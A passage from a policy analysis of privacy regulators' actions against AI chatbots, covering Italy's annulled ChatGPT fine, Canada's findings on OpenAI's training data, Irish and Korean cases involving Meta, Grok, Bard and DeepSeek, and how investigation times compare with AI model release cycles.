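5. No exception applied. The case wasn't purely Italian, the fine wasn't an urgent temporary measure, and Ireland hadn't declined to take the case.

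The judge therefore annulled both the fine and the new campaign. OpenAI's challenge didn't cover the emergency order of March 2023 or the conditions of April 2023, so the changes the company had already made didn't depend on the result.

#### The argument about completed violations

The Garante had anticipated the problem and divided the case. It accepted that Ireland should handle violations still going on in February 2024, including ChatGPT's inaccuracy, and sent those files there. It kept the violations it considered complete. OpenAI's failure to report the leak, for example, was complete when the 72-hour deadline passed on 23 March 2023. In the Garante's view, a company couldn't remove a finished violation from Italian jurisdiction by opening an office in Dublin almost a year later.

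The Garante based this distinction on a passage in the 2019 opinion, which said that the question "mainly" concerned continuing or repeated violations. The judge drew the opposite conclusion, because "mainly" implies that the opinion covers other violations too. Long-running violations are more likely to overlap with a change of establishment, which explains the word "mainly".

The judge also had practical objections to the Garante's test. It isn't always clear whether a violation has ended, so the test would create uncertainty about which authority was in charge. A court would have to study the violation itself before deciding which authority could judge it. One investigation could also be split between two authorities, as this one was. The Garante argued that the law in force at the time of the violations should apply, but the judge answered that only the facts had changed, not the law.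 Other European authorities with cases about the same conduct had passed their files to Ireland.

These practical reasons are more persuasive than the argument about one adverb, but they don't fully answer the criticism in *Establish, Then Escape?* (Christakis and Monga, 2026). Christakis and Monga point out that Ireland's power as lead authority comes from OpenAI's establishment there, and that the conduct ended before Ireland recognised that establishment. The judge took the case away from Italy without showing that Ireland could punish the earlier conduct, and if Ireland can't, no authority can. The 2019 opinion suggests that Ireland can, since it says the lead authority continues the pending case. OpenAI could still contest that in Dublin, and Christakis and Monga suggest that the EU's Court of Justice may have to decide.

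#### No ruling on whether OpenAI broke the law

OpenAI won on jurisdiction alone, and the judgment neither confirms nor rejects the Garante's findings. The judge made each side pay its own costs, partly because the questions were new. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm that represented OpenAI, announced that its client had won a "landmark" case and that the court had annulled the decision in its entirety. The announcement is accurate but omits that the ruling rested only on jurisdiction.

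### Did the Garante appeal, and has Ireland taken over?

There is no public report of an appeal. The day after the judgment, the Garante said it couldn't yet decide whether to challenge it, because the court hadn't released its reasons. The reasons became public on 28 May 2026. In November 2026, the last entry in Digital Policy Alert's timeline of the case was still the annulment of 18 March. The Garante says on its website that it has removed the decision "temporarily", which leaves room for a challenge.

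It is also unclear whether Ireland has opened a case on the files it received. *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, says only that Ireland will "presumably" deal with the violations. Ireland knew about the leak from the start. It sent OpenAI questions in April 2023 and received the answers two weeks later.

The transfer also affected cases outside Italy. Authorities in Spain, France, Poland and several German states had opened investigations of ChatGPT in spring 2023. France had received at least five complaints, and Poland was acting on one from the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik about false biographical details. The European Data Protection Board set up a task force to coordinate the work. In its May 2024 report, the task force gave only preliminary views and said in a footnote that authorities should transfer pending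 cases about continuing violations to the lead authority.

According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, no authority besides the Garante had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period by March 2026. Shortly after the Italian fine, an official from another country said a decision there was ready and would be published soon, but it never was. So the complaints in France and Poland had led to no published ruling in three years, while the Garante had obtained changes in a month without a complaint.

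### Did the order work, or did OpenAI outlast it?

The Cross-Border Data Forum's analysis makes a good case that the emergency order, more than the fine, led OpenAI to change its practices. The order forced OpenAI to deal with the Garante at once, and the company made its changes well before the Garante fined it. In 2024, OpenAI told the Garante that the measures it had added after the intervention were now part of how it operated. The annulment cancelled the fine and the second information campaign, but it didn't give OpenAI a reason to remove the objection form.

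Others are more pessimistic. PPC Land argues that the lead authority rule gives companies an incentive to base themselves in countries where enforcement is slow, and titled its follow-up article *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026). ADVANT Nctm advises AI companies to treat their choice of country, and how quickly they get recognition there, as a "strategic lever". Christakis and Monga give the example of DeepSeek, which about a dozen European authorities are investigating separately because it has no establishment in the EU. Under the Rome court's reasoning, if DeepSeek opened one and obtained recognition a month before the first fine, all those cases would have to move to its new lead authority.

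The order shows that a ban on processing can change a chatbot quickly, because the company loses its users until it complies. The annulment shows that a fine is vulnerable if the authority takes many months to finish its investigation. OpenAI says it had started its move to Ireland before the leak, so the annulment doesn't show that it moved to escape Italy.

The Garante could have avoided this defeat by sending the whole file to Ireland, as other authorities did, when Ireland became the lead authority in February 2024. It could then have objected to any draft decision it thought too lenient. The Garante would have given up control of the case and probably waited longer, but OpenAI couldn't have used the same argument to get the result annulled.

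## What have other data protection cases achieved?

Seven weeks after the Court of Rome annulled Italy's fine, four Canadian privacy authorities found that OpenAI had broken the law when it trained the models behind ChatGPT. Their report contains the most detailed official findings on the subject, but OpenAI had already retired those models. Ireland's authority has made fewer findings about AI but caused longer delays.

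### Canada's findings on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

In April 2023, Canada's federal privacy commissioner opened an investigation after someone complained that OpenAI had collected, used and disclosed their personal information without consent. A month later, the commissioner closed that complaint and, because generative AI affected all Canadians, began a joint investigation with the authorities of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta. The four authorities opened this second investigation on their own initiative and chose its scope.

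The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) covers only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The investigators questioned OpenAI employees, some in San Francisco, and tested ChatGPT in a laboratory between November 2023 and May 2024. OpenAI argued that Canadian law couldn't apply to anything it did before launching ChatGPT in November 2022, because it had no office or staff in Canada. The authorities answered that OpenAI had trained the models partly on Canadians' information, and that the training was inseparable from the service it later sold. The same reasoning would apply to any foreign developer that trains on Canadian web pages and later enters the Canadian market.

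The authorities found that OpenAI had

- collected too much personal information, including details of people's health and political views and information about children,
- trained on information from the web without valid consent,
- failed to measure how accurate ChatGPT was about real people,
- given some people no effective way to see, correct or delete their information,
- kept training data without a formal policy on when to delete it.

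OpenAI had relied partly on the information being openly accessible online. But Canadian privacy statutes exempt only certain kinds of "publicly available" information, and much of what people post on social media or forums is not exempt.

On accountability, the authorities found that OpenAI had released ChatGPT before establishing how accurate the model was or setting rules for deleting data. They quoted an OpenAI cofounder who had told *MIT Technology Review* that "our biggest concern was around factuality". The cofounder said OpenAI went ahead because limited tests suggested that the model was somewhat more factual and safer than others. OpenAI objected to the use of this remark, but it is good evidence that the company knew of the problem. The authorities came close to saying that OpenAI had released ChatGPT too soon, though only on privacy grounds. They noted that other foreseeable harms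 to individuals and society were outside their mandate.

### Why the four authorities disagreed

The authorities agreed that OpenAI had broken the law but disagreed on whether it had since fixed the problems. The federal commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, called the complaint well founded and "conditionally resolved" in *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada regarding a joint investigation* (Dufresne, 2026). He relied mainly on a new tool that finds and masks names, phone numbers and similar details in training data. He also accepted that people now know more about how chatbots are trained and are more likely to expect developers to use public web pages. He concluded that OpenAI could rely on implied consent for future models because the privacy risk was now much lower.

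That conclusion has two weaknesses. First, people have come to expect this kind of training largely because OpenAI and its competitors did it without asking, so a developer that moves early can help create the expectation that later excuses its conduct. Second, the evidence for the masking tool came from OpenAI's own evaluations, and the authorities didn't test the newer models themselves. In Dufresne's favour, the federal statute requires him to balance privacy against businesses' needs, and he made the result depend on OpenAI continuing to use and improve its safeguards.

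British Columbia and Alberta have stricter wording on consent. Without express consent, a company must generally show that people gave it the information voluntarily for the purpose in question, or that it notified them and gave them a chance to decline. Someone named on an old forum page has had neither opportunity. The two authorities therefore held that OpenAI "has not obtained, and cannot obtain" consent for the scraped data. They left the complaint unresolved and declined to judge future models.

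Both authorities could have issued a binding order but instead joined the other two in making recommendations and monitoring OpenAI's promises. Clearview AI is challenging their reading of the "publicly available" exemption in court, which may have made them cautious, though they didn't give that as a reason.

Quebec's data protection authority accepted OpenAI's response on some issues but not on consent or retention. Since September 2023, Quebec law has required online services with privacy settings to start users on the most private one. ChatGPT used people's conversations for training unless they switched this off. OpenAI argued that the rule concerned who could see the information, not how the company used it internally. The authority disagreed, adding that training could lead a model to reveal some of the information to other users. It recommended that OpenAI train on a user's conversations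 only if the user turns this on. OpenAI would lose much more data from this change than from a clearer notice, since most people never change a default. The authority said it would consider further investigation or orders after seeing what OpenAI did.

### What OpenAI changed and promised in Canada

OpenAI disagreed with the findings and maintained that it already complied with the law in most respects. It had nonetheless made several changes by the time of the report. Besides the masking tool, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder* lists web searches that let users check ChatGPT's sources, written retention rules, and a way to block particular details about a public figure. OpenAI also made promises with deadlines:

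- by August 2026, to warn people using ChatGPT without an account, before their first message, that it may train on their chats,
- by November 2026, to make the copies of personal data it gives users easier to read,
- also by November, to show that it keeps retired datasets out of model development,
- by the same date, to test a safeguard that refuses requests for the names or birth dates of public figures' young relatives.

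It must report to the authorities every quarter until it has kept all these promises.

The authorities had also asked OpenAI to stop collecting training data from sources with a lot of personal information, such as social media and discussion forums. They asked it to "untrain" its models on information it had collected without consent, or show why this was impossible. OpenAI promised neither. It said it had retired GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and hadn't used them as the base for its current models. That made untraining them largely pointless, but retiring them was a small concession, because OpenAI had already replaced GPT-4 in ChatGPT with a newer model in April 2025.

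The Canadian case clearly produced the dated promises, since OpenAI agreed to them in talks with the authorities. Its influence on the masking tool is less certain. OpenAI told the authorities about the tool in its response to their preliminary findings, but European regulators were also pressing developers to remove personal data before training. The investigation didn't delay any model releases, and OpenAI released GPT-4o, o1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 during it.

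### Google's Bard arrives late in Europe

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) delayed the EU launch of Google's Bard chatbot without issuing an order. Google released Bard in the United States and the United Kingdom in March 2023. On 10 May it extended access to about 180 countries and territories but left out the EU. In June it told the DPC it planned to launch Bard in the EU within days. The DPC replied that it had received no detailed briefing and hadn't seen a data protection impact assessment, and Google postponed the launch.

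Google launched Bard in the EU on 13 July, about a month later than planned. It gave users more information and more control over their data, and agreed to send the DPC a review three months after the launch. The DPC is not known to have been acting on a complaint.

Only that month can fairly count as a delay caused by the DPC. Google had chosen to leave out the EU in May, before it had given the DPC a launch date, perhaps because it expected trouble with regulators. Still, the DPC did delay the EU release of Bard, which then ran on PaLM 2, one of Google's most capable models. People elsewhere kept using Bard, and Google kept working on PaLM 2's successor, Gemini.

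The DPC returned to PaLM 2 in September 2024, when it opened an inquiry into whether Google had done the required impact assessment before training the model. McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2024* lists it among the authority's main AI cases that year. Gemini had already replaced PaLM 2 in the chatbot, so even a quick finding would have come too late to affect the launch. The DPC did not conclude the inquiry in 2025.

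### Meta's eleven-month pause

In March 2024 Meta told the DPC that it planned to train its language models on public posts by adults in Europe. Facebook and Instagram users originally had until 26 June to object, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Ireland, Hamburg DPAs take action on Meta's AI training model*. On 6 June the privacy group noyb complained to authorities in 11 countries and asked them to act urgently. Meta paused the plan eight days later.

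In *The DPC's Engagement with Meta on AI* (2024), Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) welcomed the pause as a decision by Meta after "intensive engagement". Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) stated more directly that Meta had agreed to the DPC's request. The DPC had been examining the plan since March, so noyb's complaints didn't start the case. They probably hastened the pause, though, because they gave 11 authorities a reason to press the DPC and a possible basis for acting themselves.

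Meta began training on the posts on 27 May 2025, according to Agence Europe's *DPC approves use of users' public personal data for Meta AI training* (2025), 11 months after the original opt-out deadline. The headline goes too far, since the DPC says that it has neither approved the training nor found it lawful. It let the plan proceed after Meta

- sent users clearer notices and gave them more time to respond,
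- made the objection form easier to use and available inside its apps,
- explained how users could make all their public posts private,
- improved its measures to remove identifying details, filter the training data and screen what the model says.

Under these terms, Meta still trained on public posts by default, and people still had to object to keep theirs out. noyb had argued that Meta should ask for consent first, but the DPC didn't require that. The Cross-Border Data Forum overstated the change when it found little resemblance between these terms and the original plan.

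Meta also had to report on how well its safeguards worked. The Law Society of Ireland's *Meta to report to DPC on AI-model training* (2025) gave October 2025 as the deadline. The DPC's annual report, published in June 2026, describes Meta's report as due once the company has completed a training run with European data. This suggests the timetable slipped, and it means the DPC let training begin before it could see how the safeguards performed.

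The pause's effect on Meta AI, the company's chatbot, is less certain. Meta launched it in the United States in September 2023 (Kroet, 2025). In June 2024 Meta said it couldn't launch the chatbot in Europe yet, because without local data it would be "second-rate". In March 2025 Meta launched a text-only version in 41 European countries, before it had trained on the disputed posts. Since Meta could offer a chatbot without that data, at least part of the nine-month wait was its own choice.

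The pause did not delay Meta's leading models either. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, five weeks after the pause began, and Europeans could download it. But in September, without being asked to by any authority, Meta withheld a licence for its image-reading Llama 3.2 models from people and companies based in the EU, saying European regulation was unpredictable. Meta may have had a real legal concern, wanted to put pressure on regulators, or both.

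The United Kingdom settled the same dispute sooner. Meta also paused its plan there in June 2024, at the request of the Information Commissioner's Office, and announced in September that it would resume with a simpler objection form. Like the DPC, the British regulator said it hadn't approved the training. It took only about three months because it didn't have to consult authorities in other countries or wait for an opinion from the European Data Protection Board, but it also obtained less detailed changes.

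### Grok and the limits of an undertaking

Unlike Meta, X didn't warn users in advance. On 7 May 2024 it began using Europeans' public posts to train its Grok chatbot, with the setting on by default, and many users learned of this only in late July. The DPC went to the Irish High Court in early August. On 8 August X gave its undertaking to stop using the posts for training, and it later made the undertaking permanent, according to William Fry's *Firm but fair DPC publishes 2024 annual report*.

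The undertaking was much narrower than a ban on training. It covered posts that X had processed between 7 May and 1 August 2024, so the company could still use later posts if it offered a way to object. It also didn't publicly settle what would happen to models that xAI, X's sister company and the developer of Grok, had already trained on the covered posts. noyb raised these gaps when it filed nine complaints on 12 August, but X had given the undertaking four days earlier, so the complaints can't have caused it.

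The DPC had told the court it was concerned about the next version of Grok, which X planned to launch that month. xAI released a test version of Grok-2 on 13 August, five days after the undertaking. The court action therefore protected a set of data but did not delay the model that had made the matter urgent.

In April 2025 the DPC opened an inquiry into whether X had lawfully used European posts to train Grok. The announcement by the Data Protection Commission (2025) doesn't mention a complaint, and in its annual report the DPC classes the inquiry as one it opened on its own initiative. After several rounds of questions, the DPC was still gathering information at the end of 2025. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, while the inquiry was open.

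The next Grok inquiry concerned images the chatbot made for its users. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* (2026) traces the scandal to January 2026, when users found that Grok could turn ordinary photos into sexualised images of real people without their consent. X limited image generation to paying subscribers and then said it would stop Grok from editing photos to show real people in revealing clothes. By then, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked the chatbot, and British and Californian officials were investigating.

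The Data Protection Commission (DPC, 2026) announced its own inquiry on 17 February, several weeks after X had made these changes. The DPC said it had been in contact with X since the first press reports, so it may have contributed to the changes, but X was also under pressure from several governments. The inquiry will consider whether X built data protection into the feature and assessed the risks beforehand. A finding on risk assessment would matter for later releases, because X could have discovered this misuse by testing the feature before launch. The DPC had announced no decision by early December, and its inquiry has not caused any version of Grok to be withdrawn or delayed.

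An informal request got a faster response in November 2026. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) asked X to stop training models on information about other people that its AI agent, Grok Bot, had gathered for users. X confirmed that it had suspended the practice, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026), which relied on *Politico*'s reporting. Users could keep using the agent.

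### Changes before a launch

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) does much of its work on AI before a product reaches Europe. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a voluntary process, separate from its formal inquiries, in which companies discuss a new product with DPC staff during development. Linkomies reports in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report* that the DPC discussed about 180 AI products and services this way between 2021 and 2025.

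One such review concerned ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks such as comparing flights and booking restaurants. OpenAI told the DPC in February 2025 that it planned to launch the tool. The DPC read OpenAI's impact assessment, asked for a demonstration of the product's safeguards, and then recommended clearer information for users. OpenAI revised a help page and added a warning that people should watch what the agent does. It launched the agent in the EU in July 2025, the same month as in the United States.

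This is close to the pre-release check that campaigners want, since a regulator examined an advanced AI product before Europeans could use it. But the DPC was looking for privacy risks, and the changes it reported were to what OpenAI told users, not to what the agent could do.

LinkedIn made larger changes. In March 2025 it told the DPC it would start training its own models on European members' data in November. After the DPC objected to parts of the plan, LinkedIn reduced the amount of data, shortened the period it came from, strengthened its measures to exclude members under 18, and added filters for sensitive material such as trade union posts. The DPC didn't report any delay to the November start. As with Meta, it stopped short of approving the training and required a report on the safeguards afterwards.

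On 4 December 2026 the Data Protection Commission (DPC) announced that several companies had dropped plans to train models on private messages that AI agents could read through users' accounts. The DPC had told them that this would break the law (*DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools*, 2026). The companies' promise is valuable to people who write to someone with an AI agent, because they may not know that the agent exists and so can't object. But the DPC didn't name the companies, so outsiders can't easily check whether they keep their promise.

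These reviews are limited as a check on releases because the company decides when to approach the regulator and how much to disclose at first. They probably still prevent more problems than inquiries do, since a company can change a plan much more easily than a trained model. Complainants can rarely take part at this stage because the plans are usually confidential.

### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

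The Chinese developer DeepSeek cooperated with one authority and rejected the jurisdiction of another. Its chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025. On 28 January Italy's Garante asked what personal data the company collected, where it stored the data and whether it used the data for training. The consumer coalition Euroconsumers complained to the Garante at about the same time, which may have contributed to the case. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The Garante called the answer completely insufficient and, on 30 January, barred the company from processing Italian users' data.

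The ban was still in force in March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. Some people in Italy may still have been able to use DeepSeek, since the clearer warnings the company promised Italy's consumer authority would otherwise be of little use.

In South Korea, DeepSeek admitted that it had not taken enough account of local privacy law when it launched. It appointed a representative there and, on the advice of the Personal Information Protection Commission, suspended new downloads of its app on 15 February 2025. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open. The commission later found that DeepSeek had sent user data, including what people typed into the chatbot, to companies in China and the United States without proper consent. DeepSeek stopped sending those messages to a Chinese cloud company on 10 April, revised its privacy policy and made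 the app available again on 28 April, about ten weeks after suspending downloads.

The difference suggests that engagement shortens a suspension. OpenAI's case supports this, since the company negotiated with the same Italian authority that banned DeepSeek and was able to restore ChatGPT within 29 days. But the comparison is imperfect because South Korea asked for less than Italy, and DeepSeek kept its existing Korean users throughout. OpenAI also had paying Italian subscribers to win back, while DeepSeek's chatbot was free. Admitting that European law applied could have exposed DeepSeek to fines across the continent, so its refusal may have been calculated.

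If a company doesn't respond to an authority, the authority can try the businesses that distribute the company's product. In June 2025, after DeepSeek ignored a request to withdraw its app from German app stores, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as unlawful content. European law required Apple and Google to review the report but not to accept it.

### Can a block stop a model that anyone can download?

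DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model on 20 January 2025, ten days before the Italian ban, under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. The ban applied to the two Chinese companies behind the chatbot, so it didn't prevent an Italian business from running R1 on its own servers, or a cloud provider from offering it to Italian customers. Microsoft had added R1 to its cloud service the day before the ban.

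The full model has 671 billion parameters and needs expensive hardware. DeepSeek also published much smaller models trained on R1's output, some of which run on an ordinary laptop. These smaller models are less capable, but anyone in Italy who has a copy can keep using it without DeepSeek's permission or an internet connection.

The block still protects privacy in an important way. People who run the model on their own computers don't send their questions to China, and such transfers were one of the Garante's main concerns. An authority can also act against a business that offers the model to customers. The GDPR exempts purely personal use at home, but that use exposes far fewer people.

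Blocking a developer's service does almost nothing to reduce the danger from a model's capabilities once the weights are public. A person who wants help with a cyberattack can download a copy and remove its safeguards. An authority would have to act before the weights are published, and none of these cases tried to stop a developer from publishing them.

### The complaints about false statements

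People who complained about ChatGPT's false statements have waited much longer. In April 2024, noyb complained that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure. The Austrian authority passed the complaint to Ireland's Data Protection Commission that September, and the commission said in March 2025 that it was still handling the case. No decision has become public.

OpenAI has since developed a possible remedy, though there is no sign that noyb's complaint led to it. The company told the Canadian authorities that it could now block particular details about a public figure, not just information about the person more broadly. That would let OpenAI suppress the wrong date, even if it still couldn't correct it.

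noyb directed Arve Hjalmar Holmen's complaint, about the false murder story, at OpenAI's American company. It argued that the Irish office didn't make the relevant decisions, so that Norway could keep the case. That complaint too has produced no published decision. ChatGPT had already stopped repeating the accusation before noyb filed, because it had begun to search the web when asked about people. noyb's remaining concern was that the false information might still be inside the model.

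In the older Polish case, Lukasz Olejnik complained in August 2023, after OpenAI didn't correct ChatGPT's errors about him when he asked. Poland's authority announced an investigation the next month, later than the first group of European cases. Its president promised to examine the matter thoroughly, but the Cross-Border Data Forum found no decision by March 2026.

These were the clearest complaints of the group because each concerned a named person and a false statement that an official could check in minutes. The move of OpenAI's European cases to Ireland slowed them down, as did the larger question of what the law requires when a model can't reliably correct a fact.

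### Delays, withdrawals, changes and findings

The table sorts the main cases by their most important effect. Meta's pause is the hardest to classify. It mainly delayed training, but it counts as a delayed release because Meta also postponed its European chatbot.

| Outcome | Case | What happened | Part played by a complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release delayed | Google's Bard, EU | Launched about a month later than planned | None known |
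| Release delayed | Meta AI, EU | Training on European posts waited 11 months, and the chatbot about nine | Probably hastened the pause |
| Service withdrawn | ChatGPT, Italy | Unavailable for 29 days | None |
| Service withdrawn | DeepSeek, Italy | Banned since January 2025 | Possibly contributed |
| Service withdrawn | DeepSeek, South Korea | No new downloads for about ten weeks | None known |
| Product changed | ChatGPT, Canada (federal case) | New notices and data controls, with dated promises | Started the case |
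| Product changed | Grok, EU (2024 case) | X gave up about 12 weeks of posts as training data | None known |
| Product changed | ChatGPT Agent and LinkedIn, EU | Clearer notices, and less training data at LinkedIn | None known |
| Finding only | ChatGPT, British Columbia and Alberta | Unlawful training, but no order | Started the federal case they joined |

Quebec's case falls between the last two groups because OpenAI satisfied Quebec's authority on some issues but not others. The two Grok inquiries, the PaLM 2 inquiry, noyb's complaints about false statements and the Polish complaint don't belong in the table yet because none has produced a published decision.

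Every delay and withdrawal was limited to one country or region. The developers kept improving their models and selling them elsewhere. Except for DeepSeek in Italy, they returned once they had changed how they handled personal data. No authority in these cases asked whether a model was too dangerous to release.

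## How fast do authorities act compared with AI releases?

An authority with emergency powers can restrict a chatbot within days, before its developer has released another model. A full investigation usually takes so long that OpenAI or Anthropic could replace its best model several times before the decision.

### The main cases in days

In the table, each count starts from the event that led to the case or, if the event's date isn't public, the announcement of the investigation. A binding measure is an order, commitment or undertaking that obliges the company to change its conduct, so a demand for documents doesn't qualify. For cases still open, the count runs to 5 December 2026. The counts measure only elapsed time, so they don't show, for example, that CAIDP's complaint caused the FTC's 2023 demand.

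| Case, trigger and start of the count | Days to first public step | Days to first binding measure | Days to final decision | Newest model by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy: data leak, 20 March 2023 | 10 | 10 | 593 (annulled after 1,094) | o1-preview |
| ChatGPT, Canada: a complaint, investigation announced April 2023 | 0 | None | About 1,100 | GPT-5.5 |
| ChatGPT, FTC: CAIDP's complaint, 30 March 2023 | 105 | None | None after 1,346 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
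| ChatGPT's wrong birth date, Austria and Ireland: noyb's complaint, April 2024 | None | None | None after about 950 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Bard, Ireland: Google's launch plan, June 2023 | A few | None | None (launched after about 30) | PaLM 2 |
| Meta's AI training, Ireland: noyb's complaints, 6 June 2024 | 8 | None | None (training began after 355) | Llama 4 |
| Grok's training, Ireland: X starts using posts, 7 May 2024 | About 90 | 93 | About 120 (court case closed) | Grok-2, test version |
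| DeepSeek, Italy's Garante: release of R1, 20 January 2025 | 8 | 10 | None reported | R1, at the time of the ban |
| DeepSeek's warnings, Italy's AGCM: own initiative, June 2025 | 0 | About 200 | About 200 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, FTC: own initiative, confirmed 30 September 2026 | 0 | None | None after 66 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 |

Only four of the ten cases have reached a final decision. The two quicker ones, on Grok's training data and DeepSeek's warnings, ended with promises from the companies and no finding that they had broken the law. Italy took 593 days and Canada about 1,100 to make findings about how OpenAI had built and launched ChatGPT. Canada's count is approximate because the investigation's exact starting date is less clear than the date the three provincial authorities joined, which Tech Newsday's *Federal privacy commissioner's investigation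 into OpenAI expands* (2023) reported as 25 May 2023. The findings came 1,077 days after that.

Newer cases aren't obviously faster. Ireland's Data Protection Commission announced its inquiry into Grok's sexualised images on 17 February 2026 and had not issued a decision 291 days later. Florida sued OpenAI 53 days after announcing its investigation, but filing a lawsuit doesn't oblige the company to change anything.

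### How often OpenAI and Anthropic replace their best models

The fairest comparison is with each company's most capable general model, leaving out smaller models and versions built only for coding. Starting in August 2025, the companies announced these releases:

- OpenAI: GPT-5 (7 August 2025), GPT-5.1 (12 November), GPT-5.2 (11 December), GPT-5.4 (5 March 2026), GPT-5.5 (24 April) and GPT-5.6 (9 July).
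- Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.1 (5 August 2025), Opus 4.5 (24 November), Opus 4.6 (5 February 2026), Opus 4.7 (16 April), Opus 4.8 (28 May), Fable 5 (9 June), Fable 5.1 (1 September) and Fable 5.2 (9 November).

The 2026 dates for OpenAI come from its *Changelog* (2026), which records when developers could first use each model. Those for Anthropic come from its *Release notes* (2026) and, for Fable 5.2, its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). Over this period, OpenAI replaced its best model every 67 days on average and Anthropic every 66, with gaps ranging from 12 to 111 days. OpenAI's list stops in July because its later releases were less regular. The company halted GPT-6.1 Astra in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached developers on 18 November, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

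At that pace, a developer would release about nine flagship models during an investigation as long as Italy's, and 16 or 17 during one as long as Canada's. The actual numbers were lower because OpenAI released models more slowly in 2023 and 2024. It released three major models during the Italian case: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and o1-preview, which AI News Today dates to 12 September 2024. It released at least ten during the Canadian case.

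Models also leave the market quickly. OpenAI retired GPT-5 from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, 190 days after launch (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic removed Opus 4.1 from its model menu after 164 days. A case that opened at launch and took as long as the Garante's would have ended more than a year after either model was withdrawn. GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for about 21 months, so a case of that length could have ended before the model was retired.

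A late finding can still be useful if it applies to newer models. Some releases change little, such as Opus 4.1, which Anthropic called an incremental update. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its provincial counterparts noted that their findings on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 may apply to later models that OpenAI developed and deployed in a similar way. A ruling that a developer needs consent for its training data would still apply to later models, but a finding that a particular model gives dangerous answers probably wouldn't.

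A company may also change its conduct before an investigation ends. The Canadian authorities reported in *Joint investigation by Canadian privacy regulators into OpenAI's ChatGPT* (2026) that OpenAI had added privacy protections throughout their inquiry. The time to a final decision therefore overstates how long the public waited for any improvement, though OpenAI may have made those changes for other reasons.

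### What makes the fast cases fast

Italy's two 10-day orders relied on emergency powers. The Garante could restrict ChatGPT and DeepSeek before a full investigation because it considered the problems serious enough to act at once. Canada's federal commissioner has no such power, and the FTC would have had to persuade a judge to order similar restrictions.

A company that wants to stay in the market can shorten a case further. The Garante agreed terms with OpenAI 12 days after the ban, and ChatGPT was back in Italy 17 days after that. DeepSeek cooperated in South Korea and resumed downloads there after 72 days, but its Italian ban was still in force after more than 13 months.

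Regulators have the most leverage over a release's timing before launch. Google had to wait while Ireland examined its plans for Bard, so it had a strong reason to answer questions quickly. Once a product is on sale, the company earns money during an investigation and loses much less by answering slowly. A review before launch need not delay the release if the company starts it early enough, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT Agent.

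A national security order in June 2026 was faster than any case in the table. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the US government ordered it to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, which it said was the only way to comply (quoted in Willison, 2026). It restored access on 1 July, after 19 days. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the outcome as a fragile truce between the company and the administration.

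The order came under export control law and did not involve a consumer or privacy complaint. It shows that a government can force a frontier model's withdrawal within days if it has a law that covers its concern. Consumer and privacy authorities are slower, partly because they must first connect the danger to a law written for another purpose.

### Where the time goes in slow cases

Gathering technical evidence explains only part of the delay in Canada. The investigators finished their laboratory tests in May 2024 and published their findings two years later. In between, they issued a preliminary report, met OpenAI several times to discuss it and considered the company's written response.

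OpenAI's new releases made that work harder. Its response described safeguards it had applied only to later models, so the authorities had to judge whether these fixed the problems they had found in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A developer that updates its product every two months will nearly always have something new to show an investigator. The authority then has to choose between examining the change, which takes longer, and basing its decision on an outdated product.

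The *rights of defence* took up a small part of the Italian case. The dates in PPC Land's timeline divide the 583 days between the emergency order and the fine into three parts:

- 302 days from the order to the formal charges,
- 76 days from the charges to the final hearing, including OpenAI's written defence,
- 205 days from the hearing to the decision.

OpenAI's formal defence accounted for 13% of the time. The Garante took almost three times as long as that to decide after the hearing. OpenAI did use some of the first period to answer questions, including 45 days for the round the Garante sent in October 2023, but the authority still accounted for most of the time. Ireland became the lead authority 322 days after the emergency order. If the Garante had imposed its fine by then, OpenAI couldn't have won on the ground that it did.

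Coordination slows cases when several authorities share responsibility. Canada's four offices applied four statutes and had to explain where their conclusions differed. They also had to address OpenAI's argument that British Columbia's office had no jurisdiction if the federal office did, before turning to the privacy questions. In Europe, a lead authority has to consult its counterparts and resolve their objections, which can take longer than hearing the company's case.

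Staffing also affects how fast authorities act, although the figures are patchy. PPC Land reports that Portugal's data protection authority opened 3,201 cases in 2025 and issued two fines totaling €47,000. The authority blames a shortage of legal specialists and a procedure that still requires paper originals and duplicates. Many of the cases were probably too minor to warrant a fine. But an authority short of specialists and slowed by paperwork will find it difficult to examine how a frontier developer filters its training data.

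Appeals can take as long as the investigation. The Rome court annulled OpenAI's fine 501 days after the Garante decided on it. OpenAI didn't have to pay in the meantime, whereas a company normally has to obey an emergency order while contesting it.

### The EU's new deadlines

The EU's 2025 regulation on cross-border GDPR cases appeared in the Official Journal on 12 December 2025 (European Parliament, *Further specifying procedural rules*). It entered into force on 1 January 2026 but applies only from 2 April 2027 (eucrim, *New Regulation Speeds Up Handling of Cross-Border GDPR Complaints*). The law firm Matheson links the regulation to criticism of delays and differing national procedures.

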